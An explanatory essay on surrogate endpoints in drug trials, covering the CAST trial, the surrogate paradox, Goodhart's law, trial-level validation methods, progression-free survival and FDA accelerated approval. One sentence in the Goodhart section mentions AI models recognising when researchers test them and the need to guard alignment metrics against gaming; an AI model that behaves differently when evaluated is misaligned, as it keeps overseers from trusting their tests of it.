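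Here, the damaged heart is a common cause of the marker and the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that adjusting for a marker in a statistical model is not equivalent to holding it fixed in an experiment. Researchers can adjust for common causes they have measured, but the healthy responders in CAST differed from other patients in ways nobody had measured.

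A convincing result would also apply only to the drug tested. For example, the statin trials supported LDL cholesterol as a surrogate, but that support did not extend to torcetrapib. This is one reason researchers now compare treatment effects across many trials.

Better prediction doesn't remove the problem either. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) considers AI models that predict heart failure from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Researchers would train such a model on untreated patients, then compare its predictions for patients before and after they take a drug. This works only if the ECG reflects every way the drug changes the risk of heart failure. Dean and colleagues call this assumption much stronger than a high association between the ECG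 and the outcome, and note that nobody can test it without observing outcomes in treated patients. They therefore suggest using a small number of observed outcomes to correct the predictions.

### The proportion of the effect explained

Full capture is all or nothing, and few markers will ever meet it exactly. In the early 1990s, statisticians proposed a measure of how close a marker comes. They estimate the drug's effect on the outcome, β, then estimate it again after adjusting for the marker, which gives β*ₛ*. The proportion of the effect explained is:

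PE = 1 − β*ₛ* / β

The proportion of the treatment effect explained (PE) is 1 if adjusting for the marker makes the drug's effect disappear, and 0 if the adjustment changes nothing. Suppose a drug lowers the logarithm of the death rate by 0.30 (a hazard ratio of 0.74), and adjusting for the marker reduces this estimated effect to 0.10. The marker then appears to explain 67 percent of the effect.

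But the estimate is usually very imprecise. Suppose both effects have a standard error of 0.10, and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.9 because they come from the same patients. The drug's benefit is clear, at three standard errors from zero. Yet by the usual approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval for PE runs from about 20 to 113 percent, so the marker could plausibly explain anywhere from a fifth of the benefit to all of it.

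An upper limit above 100 percent also shows that PE isn't a true proportion. Suppose a drug's effect on the marker lowers the log death rate by 0.30 and a side effect raises it by 0.20. The total effect is −0.10 and the effect adjusted for the marker is +0.20, so PE is 300 percent. PE can also be negative. The statin trials suggest that torcetrapib's lowering of LDL multiplied the risk of cardiovascular events by 0.87, but the drug's overall effect was to multiply it by 1.25. On those figures, LDL explained about −62 percent of the drug's effect.

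Researchers can at least tell from these odd values that the drug is doing something the marker doesn't capture. A value near 100 percent can be more misleading, because it may mean either that the drug acts only through the marker or that a harmful side effect and a beneficial one happen to cancel out. The next drug might have only the harmful effect. Factors that affect both the marker and the outcome also distort PE, because it relies on the same adjustment as the full-capture test.

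### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate, and a better surrogate can improve the outcome, while the treatment makes the outcome worse. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* and showed that it could occur even with surrogates that met the formal criteria then in use. Tyler VanderWeele showed in 2013 that a positive association between surrogate and outcome doesn't guarantee that a treatment affects both in the same direction (recounted in Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*).

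A drug can improve a marker that predicts better outcomes without improving the outcomes themselves. The most obvious cause is a side effect that outweighs the benefit. Another is a factor that affects both the marker and the outcome, which can make a useless marker look protective. The paradox can also arise without either of these, if the drug improves the marker in one group of patients and the marker protects a different group.

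In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, each has a marker that is either low or high. With a low marker, every patient has a 30 percent risk of death. A high marker would raise that risk to 35 percent for 60 of them and lower it to 10 percent for the other 40. A drug raises the marker in the 60 and lowers it in the 40.

| Patients | Marker without the drug | Risk of death | Marker with the drug | Risk of death |
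|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Low | 30% | High | 35% |
| 40 | High | 10% | Low | 30% |
| All 100 | 40 high | 22% | 60 high | 33% |

The drug has no side effects, and on average it raises the marker. The marker goes up in 60 patients and down in 40, so the share with a high marker rises by 0.2. Raising the marker also lowers deaths on average. Going from low to high adds 5 points of risk for each of the 60 patients and removes 20 points for each of the other 40, so if all 100 went from low to high, the average risk would change by 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 20, or −5 points. But the drug raises the marker in the 60 patients harmed by a high marker and lowers it in the 40 who benefit from one, so it increases risk in both groups. The total is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20, or 11 extra deaths per 100 patients.

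The drug raises deaths from 22 to 33 percent, but the usual evidence would have led researchers to expect a fall. Among untreated patients, 10 percent of those with a high marker die, compared with 30 percent of those with a low one. A researcher who applied these rates to the drug's effect on the marker would predict that deaths fall from 22 to 18 percent. Even a researcher who somehow knew the true average effect of raising the marker, −5 percentage points, would multiply it by the drug's effect on the marker, 0.2, and predict a fall of 1 point.

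A trial that counted deaths would reveal the problem. It would also show that full capture fails, because patients with a high marker have a 10 percent risk of death without the drug and a 35 percent risk with it. But a trial that measured only the marker would find high readings in 40 of every 100 patients without the drug and 60 of every 100 with it. The drug could have produced that difference by raising the marker in 20 patients per 100 and lowering it in none. Researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so the data don't show how many patients moved in each direction.

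This pattern is probably rare, since few drugs move a marker strongly in opposite directions in different patients. But the paradox can occur without it. If the drug raised the marker in the 60 patients and did not change it in the other 40, it would still cause 3 extra deaths per 100, although raising the marker in everyone would prevent 5. An off-target effect remains the better explanation for the drug cases, because there is direct evidence of such effects in several of those cases. The example refutes one defence of surrogates, that a drug must help patients if it has no side effects and the marker has a real causal benefit.

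Researchers have since looked for conditions that exclude the paradox. It cannot occur, for instance, if the drug never worsens anyone's marker, a better marker never harms anyone, and the drug does no harm by another route. A trial can't confirm these conditions, because they concern individual patients and a trial compares groups. Liu and colleagues therefore consider many ways in which patients' outcomes with and without the drug might be related, all consistent with the trial data, and measure how useful the surrogate would be in the worst case. When the data are compatible with harm, this measure shrinks towards zero. Their approach is safer than assuming a favourable pattern, but it can also lead researchers to reject a surrogate that works.

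### Goodhart's law without an opponent

People often explain failures like these with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once someone uses it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse under pressure "for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people tend to group under this name.

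*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If a marker result equals the true benefit plus random error, then choosing the best result also selects for lucky errors. Suppose a company runs small trials of 20 compounds and picks the one with the best marker result. If the true benefits vary as much as the errors, about half of the winner's apparent advantage over the average compound is luck. The winner is still likely to be better than an average compound, so noise alone tends to lead to disappointing drugs more than harmful ones.

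*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a measure outside the range where researchers observed its relationship to the outcome. Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL cholesterol, to levels that few people in the general population have. Even if moderately higher HDL had protected people, researchers would have had little evidence about the effects of such extreme levels.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the intervention changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. One form is changing the measure directly without changing what it used to reflect, as a teacher would by altering students' grades. Suppressing extra heartbeats without repairing the scarred heart muscle is similar. A drug can also interfere with the measurement. Finasteride lowers prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker doctors use to decide which men need a biopsy. It also shrinks the prostate, which could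 change how often a biopsy gives a false positive. Fleming and DeMets warned that these effects could distort the number of cancers found in each trial arm.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a story about colonial India, where officials supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras and some people gamed it by breeding cobras. The other three mechanisms can make a marker fail without any gaming, as with counts of extra heartbeats.

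People involved in a trial can game a marker. A company might measure it at the most flattering time, and a doctor who knows which patients are on the drug might record borderline events differently. Blinding, independent review and fixing the analysis in advance help prevent this. CAST had a placebo group, blinded its main comparison and counted deaths correctly. Those precautions revealed the harm, but they didn't make the suppression of extra heartbeats a better surrogate. Even when everyone is honest, researchers have to learn what the drug does to the outcome to prevent a causal failure. Some AI models can recognise when researchers are testing them, so alignment metrics may need protection against both gaming and causal failure.

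### Useful drugs that leave the marker unmoved

Surrogates can also make an effective drug look useless. Fleming and DeMets describe a trial in chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder. In children with this disease, certain immune cells engulf bacteria but can't produce the burst of reactive oxygen that normally kills them, so the children get repeated, often life-threatening infections. Researchers thought a protein called interferon gamma might restore the burst.

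Researchers testing interferon gamma in children originally planned to keep the control group on placebo only long enough to measure two markers, the production of superoxide (a reactive form of oxygen) and the killing of bacteria. Before the trial began, they redesigned it to follow the children for longer and count serious infections. The drug reduced the rate of these infections by 70 percent but had no detectable effect on either marker. Under the original plan, the researchers would probably have concluded that it didn't work.

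The drug evidently helped through some mechanism that the markers didn't measure. The markers had seemed sensible because they measured the defect that causes the disease, but researchers can understand how a disease works without knowing how a treatment for it works.

The case also shows a limit of Fleming and DeMets' advice to use surrogates mainly in earlier, smaller trials, to decide which treatments deserve a large trial with clinical endpoints. The large trial would protect patients from drugs that improve only the marker, but a drug like interferon gamma would fail the screening and never reach the large trial. In Fleming's review of HIV drugs, CD4 counts improved significantly in only two of the four trials in which treatment extended survival.

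Screening drugs with a surrogate can still be worthwhile, because running a mortality trial for every compound would be too expensive. If a drug improves the marker but harms patients, a later trial can reveal the deaths, as CAST did. But developers usually abandon a useful drug that doesn't change the marker, so no later trial shows that it works. The known cases of this second error come mostly from trials that measured the clinical endpoint anyway, so it is probably more common than the published examples suggest.

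## How a surrogate is validated across trials

A single trial shows how much one drug changed a marker and how much it changed the outcome. On a graph of one effect against the other, the trial is a single point, and a line through it could have any slope. To predict a new drug's effect on the outcome from its effect on the marker, researchers need many trials that recorded both, preferably with drugs that changed the marker by different amounts. In the late 1990s, statisticians worked out how to combine such trials.

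### Association across patients and across trials

Suppose three cancer trials test drugs that delay tumour growth by one, three and five months and extend life by four, zero and two months, respectively. Within each trial, the patients whose tumours take longest to grow may also live longest, because some people have slow-growing tumours whichever treatment they get. A doctor could then use tumour growth to tell a patient how long she is likely to live, but a regulator couldn't use it to choose among the drugs, because the drug with the shortest delay in growth added the most months of life.

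In this example, tumour growth predicts survival across patients but not across trials. A regulator needs the trial-level association, which is how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the clinical endpoint.

Agencies that decide which treatments a health system will pay for rank the evidence for a surrogate by type. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes a widely used framework with three levels. Biological plausibility is the lowest, association between the surrogate and the outcome across patients is the next, and association between treatment effects on the surrogate and on the outcome in randomised trials is the highest. Extra heartbeats before the CAST trial and HDL cholesterol before the torcetrapib trials both had the two lower kinds of evidence.

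### One pair of effects per trial

Daniels and Hughes (1997), in *Meta-analysis for the evaluation of potential surrogate markers*, took a pair of numbers from each trial comparison. One is the treatment's effect on the marker, γ. The other is its effect on the outcome, θ, on the scale of the logarithm of the hazard ratio, where 0 means no effect and a negative number means fewer events. They then fitted a line through the pairs:

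θ = α + βγ + *e*

The slope β is how much the effect on the outcome changes when the effect on the marker grows by one unit. If β is zero, the marker is useless as a surrogate. The intercept α is the expected effect on the outcome when a drug doesn't change the marker, so it should be close to zero for a good surrogate. The last term, *e*, is how far a trial's true effect on the outcome is from the line, and its standard deviation, τ, would be zero for a perfect surrogate.

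Each trial estimates a treatment's true effects on the surrogate and the clinical outcome from a limited number of patients. Because the same patients provide both estimates, chance can push the two in related directions and create an apparent association. The Daniels and Hughes model allows for this. Statisticians still use it, and *A New Frequentist Implementation of the Daniels and Hughes Bivariate Meta-Analysis Model* (Jackson, Sweeting and colleagues, 2025) presents a new way of fitting it.

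Daniels and Hughes applied the model to 15 HIV trials with 24 treatment comparisons. The marker was the change in CD4 count after six months, and the outcome was AIDS or death within two years. The rate of AIDS or death was about 8 percent lower for every 10 cells per cubic millimetre that a treatment gained over its comparator. The intercept was compatible with zero. But in a trial of typical precision, a treatment had to gain 30 or 40 cells over its comparator before its benefit was reasonably certain, and only 8 of the 24 comparisons showed a gain of at least 30.

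This probably helps explain why improved CD4 counts barely predicted a benefit in Fleming's review of HIV trials. Fleming counted any statistically significant improvement, however small, and a small improvement is weak evidence about the outcome.

Daniels and Hughes also left out each comparison in turn and predicted its result from the others. All 24 results fell within the 95 percent prediction intervals. This was a fairly weak test, because the intervals were so wide that 23 of them were also consistent with no effect. The largest miss, relative to its uncertainty, came from a trial that added nevirapine, which belonged to a newer class than most of the drugs in the other trials. The model predicted about 21 percent fewer events, but there were 23 percent more. Chance could easily explain the difference, but a different relationship between marker and outcome in the newer class could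 also explain it.

The method doesn't require a marker to capture a treatment's full effect, which is the strictest of Prentice's criteria. Analyses of single trials suggested that CD4 counts explained no more than about 30 percent of the benefit of zidovudine, the first HIV drug. Daniels and Hughes point out that such a marker can still predict well across trials if it captures a similar share of every drug's effect. If a drug's total benefit is always about three times the part that runs through the marker, the slope is steeper but the prediction still holds. The marker predicts poorly when the share varies from drug to drug.

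### How well the line fits

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, summarised the fit in a single number. In its simplest form, with *a* as the effects on the surrogate and *b* as the effects on the outcome, the trial-level R-squared is:

R² = cov(*a*, *b*)² / [var(*a*) × var(*b*)]

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in treatment effects on the outcome across trials that the effects on the surrogate account for. It is 1 if every trial lies on the regression line relating the two effects, and 0 if the effects on the surrogate don't help predict the effects on the outcome. Buyse and colleagues calculated a separate R² for the association between the surrogate and the outcome across patients, and wanted both values to be close to 1.

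The paper tested the method on four trials in advanced ovarian cancer, with 1,194 patients, using time until the cancer progressed as the surrogate for survival. Four points are too few for a useful regression, so it treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate small trial, which gave 50 units in total. R² was 0.94 across units and 0.89 across patients, and the paper concluded that time to progression could replace survival as the endpoint in this disease.

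A second example concerned an eye disease that gradually destroys central vision. The surrogate was the change in a patient's vision after six months, and the final endpoint was the change after a year. R² was only 0.69 across 36 hospitals and 0.48 across patients. Buyse and colleagues judged the six-month result unreliable, although it was the same measurement taken half a year earlier.

The ovarian result is less certain than the R² of 0.94 suggests. Some of the hospitals had only two patients, so their estimated treatment effects were mostly chance, and a patient who happens to live long usually also progresses late. Part of the association between effects across hospitals therefore reflects the association between outcomes in individual patients. When Buyse and colleagues fitted a model that separates the two, R² stayed about the same (0.95), but its standard error rose from 0.017 to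 0.098. All four trials also compared the same two drug combinations, so the 50 points show how the effect of adding one drug varied from place to place, but can't show whether a different drug would fall on the same line.

There is no natural cut-off for a good fit. The German institute that assesses treatments for the country's health insurers uses the correlation, which is the square root of R². According to *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia*, the institute counts a correlation of 0.85 or more as strong support for a surrogate and 0.7 or less as weak. The eye example would have a correlation of 0.83, just short of strong.

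### The surrogate threshold effect

*Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) proposed a measure of the same name, the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can predict a benefit on the clinical endpoint with stated confidence. A company with a new drug can use this threshold to judge whether its own result on the surrogate is large enough, which it can't do with R².

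Suppose that many past trials in some cancer give an intercept of 0, a slope of 0.5 and a residual standard deviation of 0.1, all on the log hazard ratio scale. If a new drug changes the log hazard ratio for progression by *x*, the predicted change for death is 0.5*x*, and the 95 percent limits lie 1.96 × 0.1 = 0.196 on either side. To predict a survival benefit, the upper limit must be below zero:

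0.5*x* + 0.196 < 0, so *x* < −0.392

The hazard ratio for progression must therefore be below e^−0.392, or about 0.68.

| Hazard ratio for progression | Predicted hazard ratio for death | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.74 to 1.09 |
| 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.68 to 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.64 to 0.94 |

A drug that cuts the rate of progression by 20 percent does not qualify. The best prediction is that it cuts deaths by 11 percent, but it could also raise them by 9 percent.

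This calculation makes the surrogate look more reliable than it is, because it treats the drug's effect on progression as known exactly. In a trial with about 180 progressions, the log hazard ratio has a standard error of about 0.15. Half of that error carries over to the prediction, whose standard deviation grows from 0.1 to √(0.1² + 0.075²), or 0.125. The observed hazard ratio then has to be below about 0.61. Uncertainty about the line would lower the threshold further.

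The threshold also avoids a weakness of R², which depends on the range of drugs that researchers happened to test. In the example, R² would be 0.5 if the log hazard ratios for progression had a standard deviation of 0.2 across the past trials, and 0.8 if the standard deviation were 0.4. The line, the scatter around it and the threshold would be the same in both cases.

### Progression-free survival

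Researchers have tested progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in many cancers. It predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but has shown little validity in breast cancer, according to *Proxy Praxis* (2025), an essay from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Bevacizumab, for example, delayed progression in breast cancer without extending survival.

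In 2007, Buyse and others analysed 10 trials of chemotherapy for colorectal cancer and found a correlation of 0.99 between treatment effects on progression-free survival and on overall survival. Without one highly influential trial, the correlation fell to 0.74. Burzykowski and others (2008) found a correlation of 0.48 in 11 breast cancer trials, with a confidence interval so wide that it included both no relationship and a perfect one. The breast cancer data therefore didn't validate progression-free survival as a surrogate, or prove it useless.

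Results elsewhere are also mixed. An international group pooled 20 trials in advanced gastric cancer, with 4,069 patients, and found that treatment effects on progression-free survival and overall survival were only moderately correlated, so it could not validate progression-free survival as a surrogate. Oba, Paoletti and colleagues (2020) recount this result in a later study. In lung cancer, *Validating ORR and PFS as surrogate endpoints* found that the strength of the surrogate depended on the type of trial.

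One likely reason for the differences is how long patients live after their cancer progresses. A drug that delays progression will probably delay death too if patients die within a few months of progressing, but if they live for several years, later treatments and the lasting effects of the first drug have more time to change the outcome. Progression-free survival therefore probably predicts overall survival best when patients die soon after progression, which is also when using it shortens a trial least. In the ovarian trials, for example, most patients died within a year of progression, and Buyse and colleagues acknowledged that using the surrogate would bring only modest gains.

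Patient-level correlations for this endpoint are also inflated. Death counts as an event in progression-free survival, so a patient's progression-free survival can never be longer than her overall survival. The two would be correlated to some extent even if tumour growth did not affect when people die. Many analyses can't examine the patient level at all. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* notes that evaluating both levels requires pooled records of individual patients, while published hazard ratios are enough for the trial level.

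### Drugs that slowed the cancer while deaths rose

Venetoclax blocks a protein that helps cancer cells survive. In the BELLINI trial (Kumar et al., 2020), 194 patients with relapsed multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer, received venetoclax with two standard drugs, and 97 others received a placebo with the same drugs. Median progression-free survival was 22.4 months on venetoclax and 11.5 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 0.63 (0.44 to 0.90). But 41 patients on venetoclax had died (21 percent), compared with 11 on placebo (11 percent), a hazard ratio for death of 2.03 (1.04 to 3.95). Eight patients on venetoclax and none on placebo died of infections that began during treatment.

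The earlier hazard ratio was imprecise because it was based on 52 deaths, and it fell to 1.19 (0.80 to 1.77) in the final analysis, after nearly four years of follow-up. Venetoclax may not have raised mortality over the long run, but it still roughly doubled the time to progression with no visible survival benefit.

PI3K inhibitors, which block an enzyme that cancerous and healthy immune cells both use, showed a similar pattern in lymphoma and in chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a closely related disease. In the DUO trial, 319 patients with relapsed leukaemia or its lymphoma form took either duvelisib or the antibody ofatumumab. Duvelisib had a hazard ratio of 0.52 for progression or death, but after five years the ratio for death was 1.09 (0.79 to 1.51). In the UNITY-CLL trial, 421 patients took either umbralisib with an antibody or an older chemotherapy combination. The hazard ratios were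 0.55 for progression or death and 1.23 for death. In 2016, Gilead stopped three trials that added idelalisib, the first approved drug of this class, to other treatments for leukaemia and lymphoma. In those trials, 7.4 percent of patients on idelalisib died, many from infections, compared with 3.5 percent on placebo.

The evidence for harm is strongest for idelalisib. The DUO interval is compatible with a 21 percent reduction in deaths, and some patients in its control arm switched to duvelisib after their cancer progressed, which would reduce any measured difference in survival. Still, if the surrogate worked, benefits on progression this large should have produced a clear survival gain. Hazard ratios of 0.63 and 0.52 would both have passed the threshold of 0.68 from the invented line in the previous example.

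Progression-free survival counts both progressions and deaths, but progressions are usually much more common, so the measure can improve while deaths rise. For example, a large fall in progressions outweighs a smaller rise in fatal infections.

### How many surrogates meet the standard

In 2024, Joshua Wallach and his colleagues checked the evidence for 37 surrogate markers in the FDA's table, covering 32 chronic diseases other than cancer. *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers Used as Endpoints* (Jordan, 2024) reports that for 22 of the markers (59 percent), they found no published meta-analysis of trials relating a treatment's effect on the marker to any clinical outcome. Of the other 15, only 3 had consistently strong associations, according to the Institute for Progress.

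So 3 of 37 markers clearly met the trial-level standard. For most of the other 34, nobody has published the test, and the FDA may have seen data that outsiders haven't. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* points out that FDA officials had said ordinary approvals based on surrogates usually rested, at a minimum, on meta-analyses of this kind. It adds that companies treat every marker in the table as accepted, whatever the evidence behind it.

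Between 2013 and 2023, 61 "breakthrough" uses won ordinary approval on surrogates alone, according to *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies*. Of these, 22 relied on a surrogate that the table did not list for that use. In 12 of those cases the table listed the surrogate for a different use, and in the other 10 it did not list the surrogate at all.

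The FDA also runs a newer programme that does require trial-level evidence, and any company can use a surrogate it qualifies in a defined setting. On 19 December 2025 it qualified bone mineral density for osteoporosis trials. The effort began in 2013 and needed no new trials, since osteoporosis researchers had routinely measured bone density for decades. The Institute for Progress counts only four more surrogates in the pipeline, and complains that the programme holds new surrogates to a high standard while old ones stay in use by precedent.

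The surrogate threshold effect for bone density depends on which outcome is being predicted. Black and colleagues (2020) pooled the records of 91,779 participants in 23 placebo-controlled trials. They estimated that a drug must raise hip bone density by 1.4 percent over two years, relative to placebo, to predict fewer spinal fractures, and by 3.2 percent to predict fewer hip fractures.

Even when a surrogate passes validation, readers who take its effect as the size of the clinical benefit will usually expect too much. Ciani and colleagues (2013) compared 84 trials that had a surrogate as the primary outcome with 101 that had an outcome patients care about. The surrogate trials reported treatment effects about 47 percent larger on average (a ratio of odds ratios of 1.47, with an interval of 1.07 to 2.01), and 62 percent of them reported a positive result, compared with 37 percent of the others.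 The two groups tested different treatments, so the choice of endpoint may not explain the whole gap. But some gap is likely, because a drug usually changes a measurement close to its direct action more than a distant one. In the two larger ovarian trials, the effect on survival was about 65 percent of the effect on progression.

### New drugs and new patients

Researchers can fit the line only to drugs already tested on the clinical endpoint. Buyse and colleagues say that applying it to a new treatment takes a "leap of faith", based mainly on biology. They argue that a relationship deserves more trust if it holds across different patients, trial designs and treatments. That is reasonable, but a drug with a new mechanism may still not follow the relationship.

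The bone density thresholds would have predicted the wrong result for fluoride. In the four-year trial in which fluoride increased fractures, it also raised bone density at the neck of the thigh bone, part of the hip, by about 12 percent. That is nearly four times the threshold for predicting fewer hip fractures. The thresholds may still be sound for the drugs in the pooled trials.

Statisticians can partly account for differences between drug classes. *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* (2020) presents models in which each class has its own relationship between surrogate and outcome, but the estimate for each class also draws on data from the others. Suppose that in the earlier cancer example the slope averages 0.5 but varies between classes with a standard deviation of 0.2. For a drug from an untested class, the variance of the prediction becomes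 0.1² + 0.2²*x*². The threshold moves from a hazard ratio of 0.68 to about 0.53, so a drug that cuts progression by 40 percent would no longer qualify.

Using even this threshold means assuming that the new drug class resembles the earlier ones about as much as they resemble each other. An off-target effect like torcetrapib's can harm patients regardless of how far the marker moves, and researchers can't detect it from the spread of slopes estimated from other drugs.

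In a rival approach called principal stratification, researchers imagine sorting patients by what each one's marker would be with and without the drug. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* gives two requirements for a valid surrogate under this approach. The drug must affect the outcome only in patients whose marker it affects, and the surrogate must predict the outcome well in a future trial. Flecainide would violate the first requirement if it killed patients whose extra heartbeats it left unchanged.

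Principal stratification compares the same kind of patient with and without the drug, which is an advantage over comparing trials. Trials differ in their patients, dates and control treatments as well as in their drugs, and those differences can create or hide an association between effects on the surrogate and effects on the outcome. But nobody can observe one patient both with and without the drug, so researchers can't tell who belongs in which group without further assumptions. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, note that most criteria in the literature have a similar problem. Even infinitely many randomised trials would not reveal how closely a treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome are related in individual patients.

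Margueritte and colleagues instead combine several early measurements into one score, chosen so that the treatment's effect on the score best matches its effect on the outcome among patients with similar characteristics. They learn the score from existing patient records before the trial begins. For the score to work in a new group of patients, people with the same characteristics must respond to the treatment in the same way, and the same early measurements must imply the same outcome. The treatment must also affect the outcome only through those measurements, which is the full capture condition applied to a set of markers instead of one.

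Liu and colleagues also apply trial results to new patients. They reweight the results of a completed trial to match the new group's age, health and other recorded characteristics, assuming that patients who share these characteristics would respond alike. They tested the method on kidney disease trials, using the change in kidney function after 18 months as a surrogate for the change after two years. Researchers need only the new patients' characteristics from before treatment, so they can use the method before anyone in the new group has taken the drug.

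Li and Wei (2026) argue in *SurroPilot* that a surrogate can work in one subgroup and fail in another, and that a single figure for all patients hides this. In the BELLINI trial, patients whose myeloma cells carried a particular chromosome change seemed to do better on venetoclax than the rest, though there were only about 35 of them. If researchers have recorded such a characteristic, they can adjust for a new group that has more or fewer of these patients. They can't make a similar adjustment for a drug with a new mechanism, because none of the earlier patients took it.

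## Accelerated approval: acting on a surrogate before it is validated

To validate a surrogate, researchers need many completed trials that recorded the clinical endpoint. For a new type of drug, or a disease that nobody has treated successfully, those trials don't exist yet. Accelerated approval lets American patients get a drug without waiting for them. The FDA approves the drug on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, doctors start prescribing it, and the company runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether the benefit is real.

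### The legal standard

A drug qualifies if it treats a serious or life-threatening condition and offers a meaningful advantage over existing treatments, according to a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. The company still needs good evidence that the drug changes the surrogate. The law allows uncertainty only about whether that change improves how patients feel, function or survive. If the confirmatory trial shows a benefit, the FDA converts the accelerated approval to an ordinary one. If it doesn't, the agency can withdraw the approval.

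Accelerated approval came out of the HIV epidemic. Since the 1960s, American law had required companies to prove in rigorous trials that their drugs worked, and people with AIDS were dying before such trials could finish. In the 1980s, the FDA official Robert Temple had distinguished validated surrogates from those only likely to predict benefit, as the Institute for Progress recounts. In 1992 the FDA used that distinction to create a separate route to approval.

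### HIV drugs and imatinib

The CD4 count, the first HIV surrogate, turned out to be a weak guide. In the Concorde trial (1994), 1,749 people who had HIV but no symptoms took the drug zidovudine either at once or only when they became ill. Immediate treatment raised CD4 counts, but after three years 92 percent of the people treated at once were alive, compared with 94 percent of those who waited.

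Viral load proved to be a better surrogate. In March 1996 the FDA gave accelerated approval to indinavir, one of the first protease inhibitors, because it lowered viral load and raised CD4 counts. Hammer and colleagues (1997) tested it in 1,156 patients who were taking two older drugs. Of those who added indinavir, 6 percent developed AIDS or died, compared with 11 percent of those who didn't. The trial stopped early, less than a year after the approval. Results like these are part of why the FDA now accepts viral load for ordinary approval.

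Imatinib (Gleevec) treats chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer that begins when two chromosomes swap pieces and create an abnormal protein. The drug blocks that protein. In one of the studies behind its approval in 2001, Kantarjian and colleagues gave it to 454 patients for whom the older drug interferon had failed. In 60 percent of them, the share of bone marrow cells with the abnormal chromosome fell to about a third or less. Before imatinib, patients typically lived five or six years after diagnosis. In a later randomised trial, 83 percent of those who started on imatinib were alive after ten years.

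Imatinib's marker was unusually likely to prove a valid surrogate, because the disease has one main cause and the marker measures how many cells carry it. The later trial also shows why a survival benefit can be hard to confirm. About two thirds of the control patients switched to imatinib, and 79 percent of the control group were alive after ten years. The difference in survival between the arms therefore greatly understates the drug's benefit.

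### Four premises

The case for early approval depends on four claims:

1. Patients with the disease cannot wait for a trial on the clinical endpoint.
2. The surrogate is reasonably likely to predict a benefit.
3. The company will complete the confirmatory trial promptly.
4. The FDA will withdraw the drug if the trial fails.

The first two are reasons to approve early. The other two limit the damage when the surrogate turns out to be wrong.

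The first premise was plainly true of AIDS in 1992. The time the pathway saves now varies a lot. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that about half of the accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021 had converted to ordinary approval, after a median of 3.2 years. Merck says the pathway made its cancer drug pembrolizumab (Keytruda) available about three years sooner, although in melanoma, its first use, ordinary approval came only a year after the accelerated one.

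Drugs with large benefits often need accelerated approval least, because a trial can detect a large effect quickly. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) describes a study in which cancer drugs with greater clinical benefit converted to regular approval sooner, sometimes by years. Several effective treatments for rare diseases, such as nusinersen for spinal muscular atrophy, reached patients without accelerated approval. But getting a very good drug to patients even one year earlier matters when many people need it.

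### How likely is "reasonably likely"?

The law doesn't attach a probability to "reasonably likely", and reviewers can disagree widely about what it means. In 2016 the FDA considered eteplirsen (Exondys 51) for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease of boys who can't make enough of the protein dystrophin. People with a milder form of the disease typically have 10 to 50 percent of the normal amount, and key FDA staff thought a drug would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10 percent to be reasonably likely to help. In eteplirsen's trials dystrophin stayed below 1 percent of normal, and boys did no better on a six-minute walking test. The FDA approved the drug anyway, against the recommendation of its scientific staff and its advisory committee, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Its maker, Sarepta, has still not produced the confirmatory data. In November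 2025 the company published trials of two similar drugs, and boys who took them for 96 weeks were not significantly better at climbing stairs than boys on placebo.

Eteplirsen's approval wasn't typical. The HHS inspector general later reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three (*How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*). In all three, the FDA had overridden objections from its own reviewers, its outside advisers or both.

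The best test of the pathway as a whole is how often a benefit on the surrogate led to a benefit for patients. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 approvals granted from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life in 20 cases (43 percent) and neither in 19. The other 7 had no results yet.

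The true success rate is probably above 43 percent, because some trials were too small to detect a survival gain, and in others control patients switched to the new drug, as they did with imatinib. But there is little reason to think the rate is close to 100 percent.

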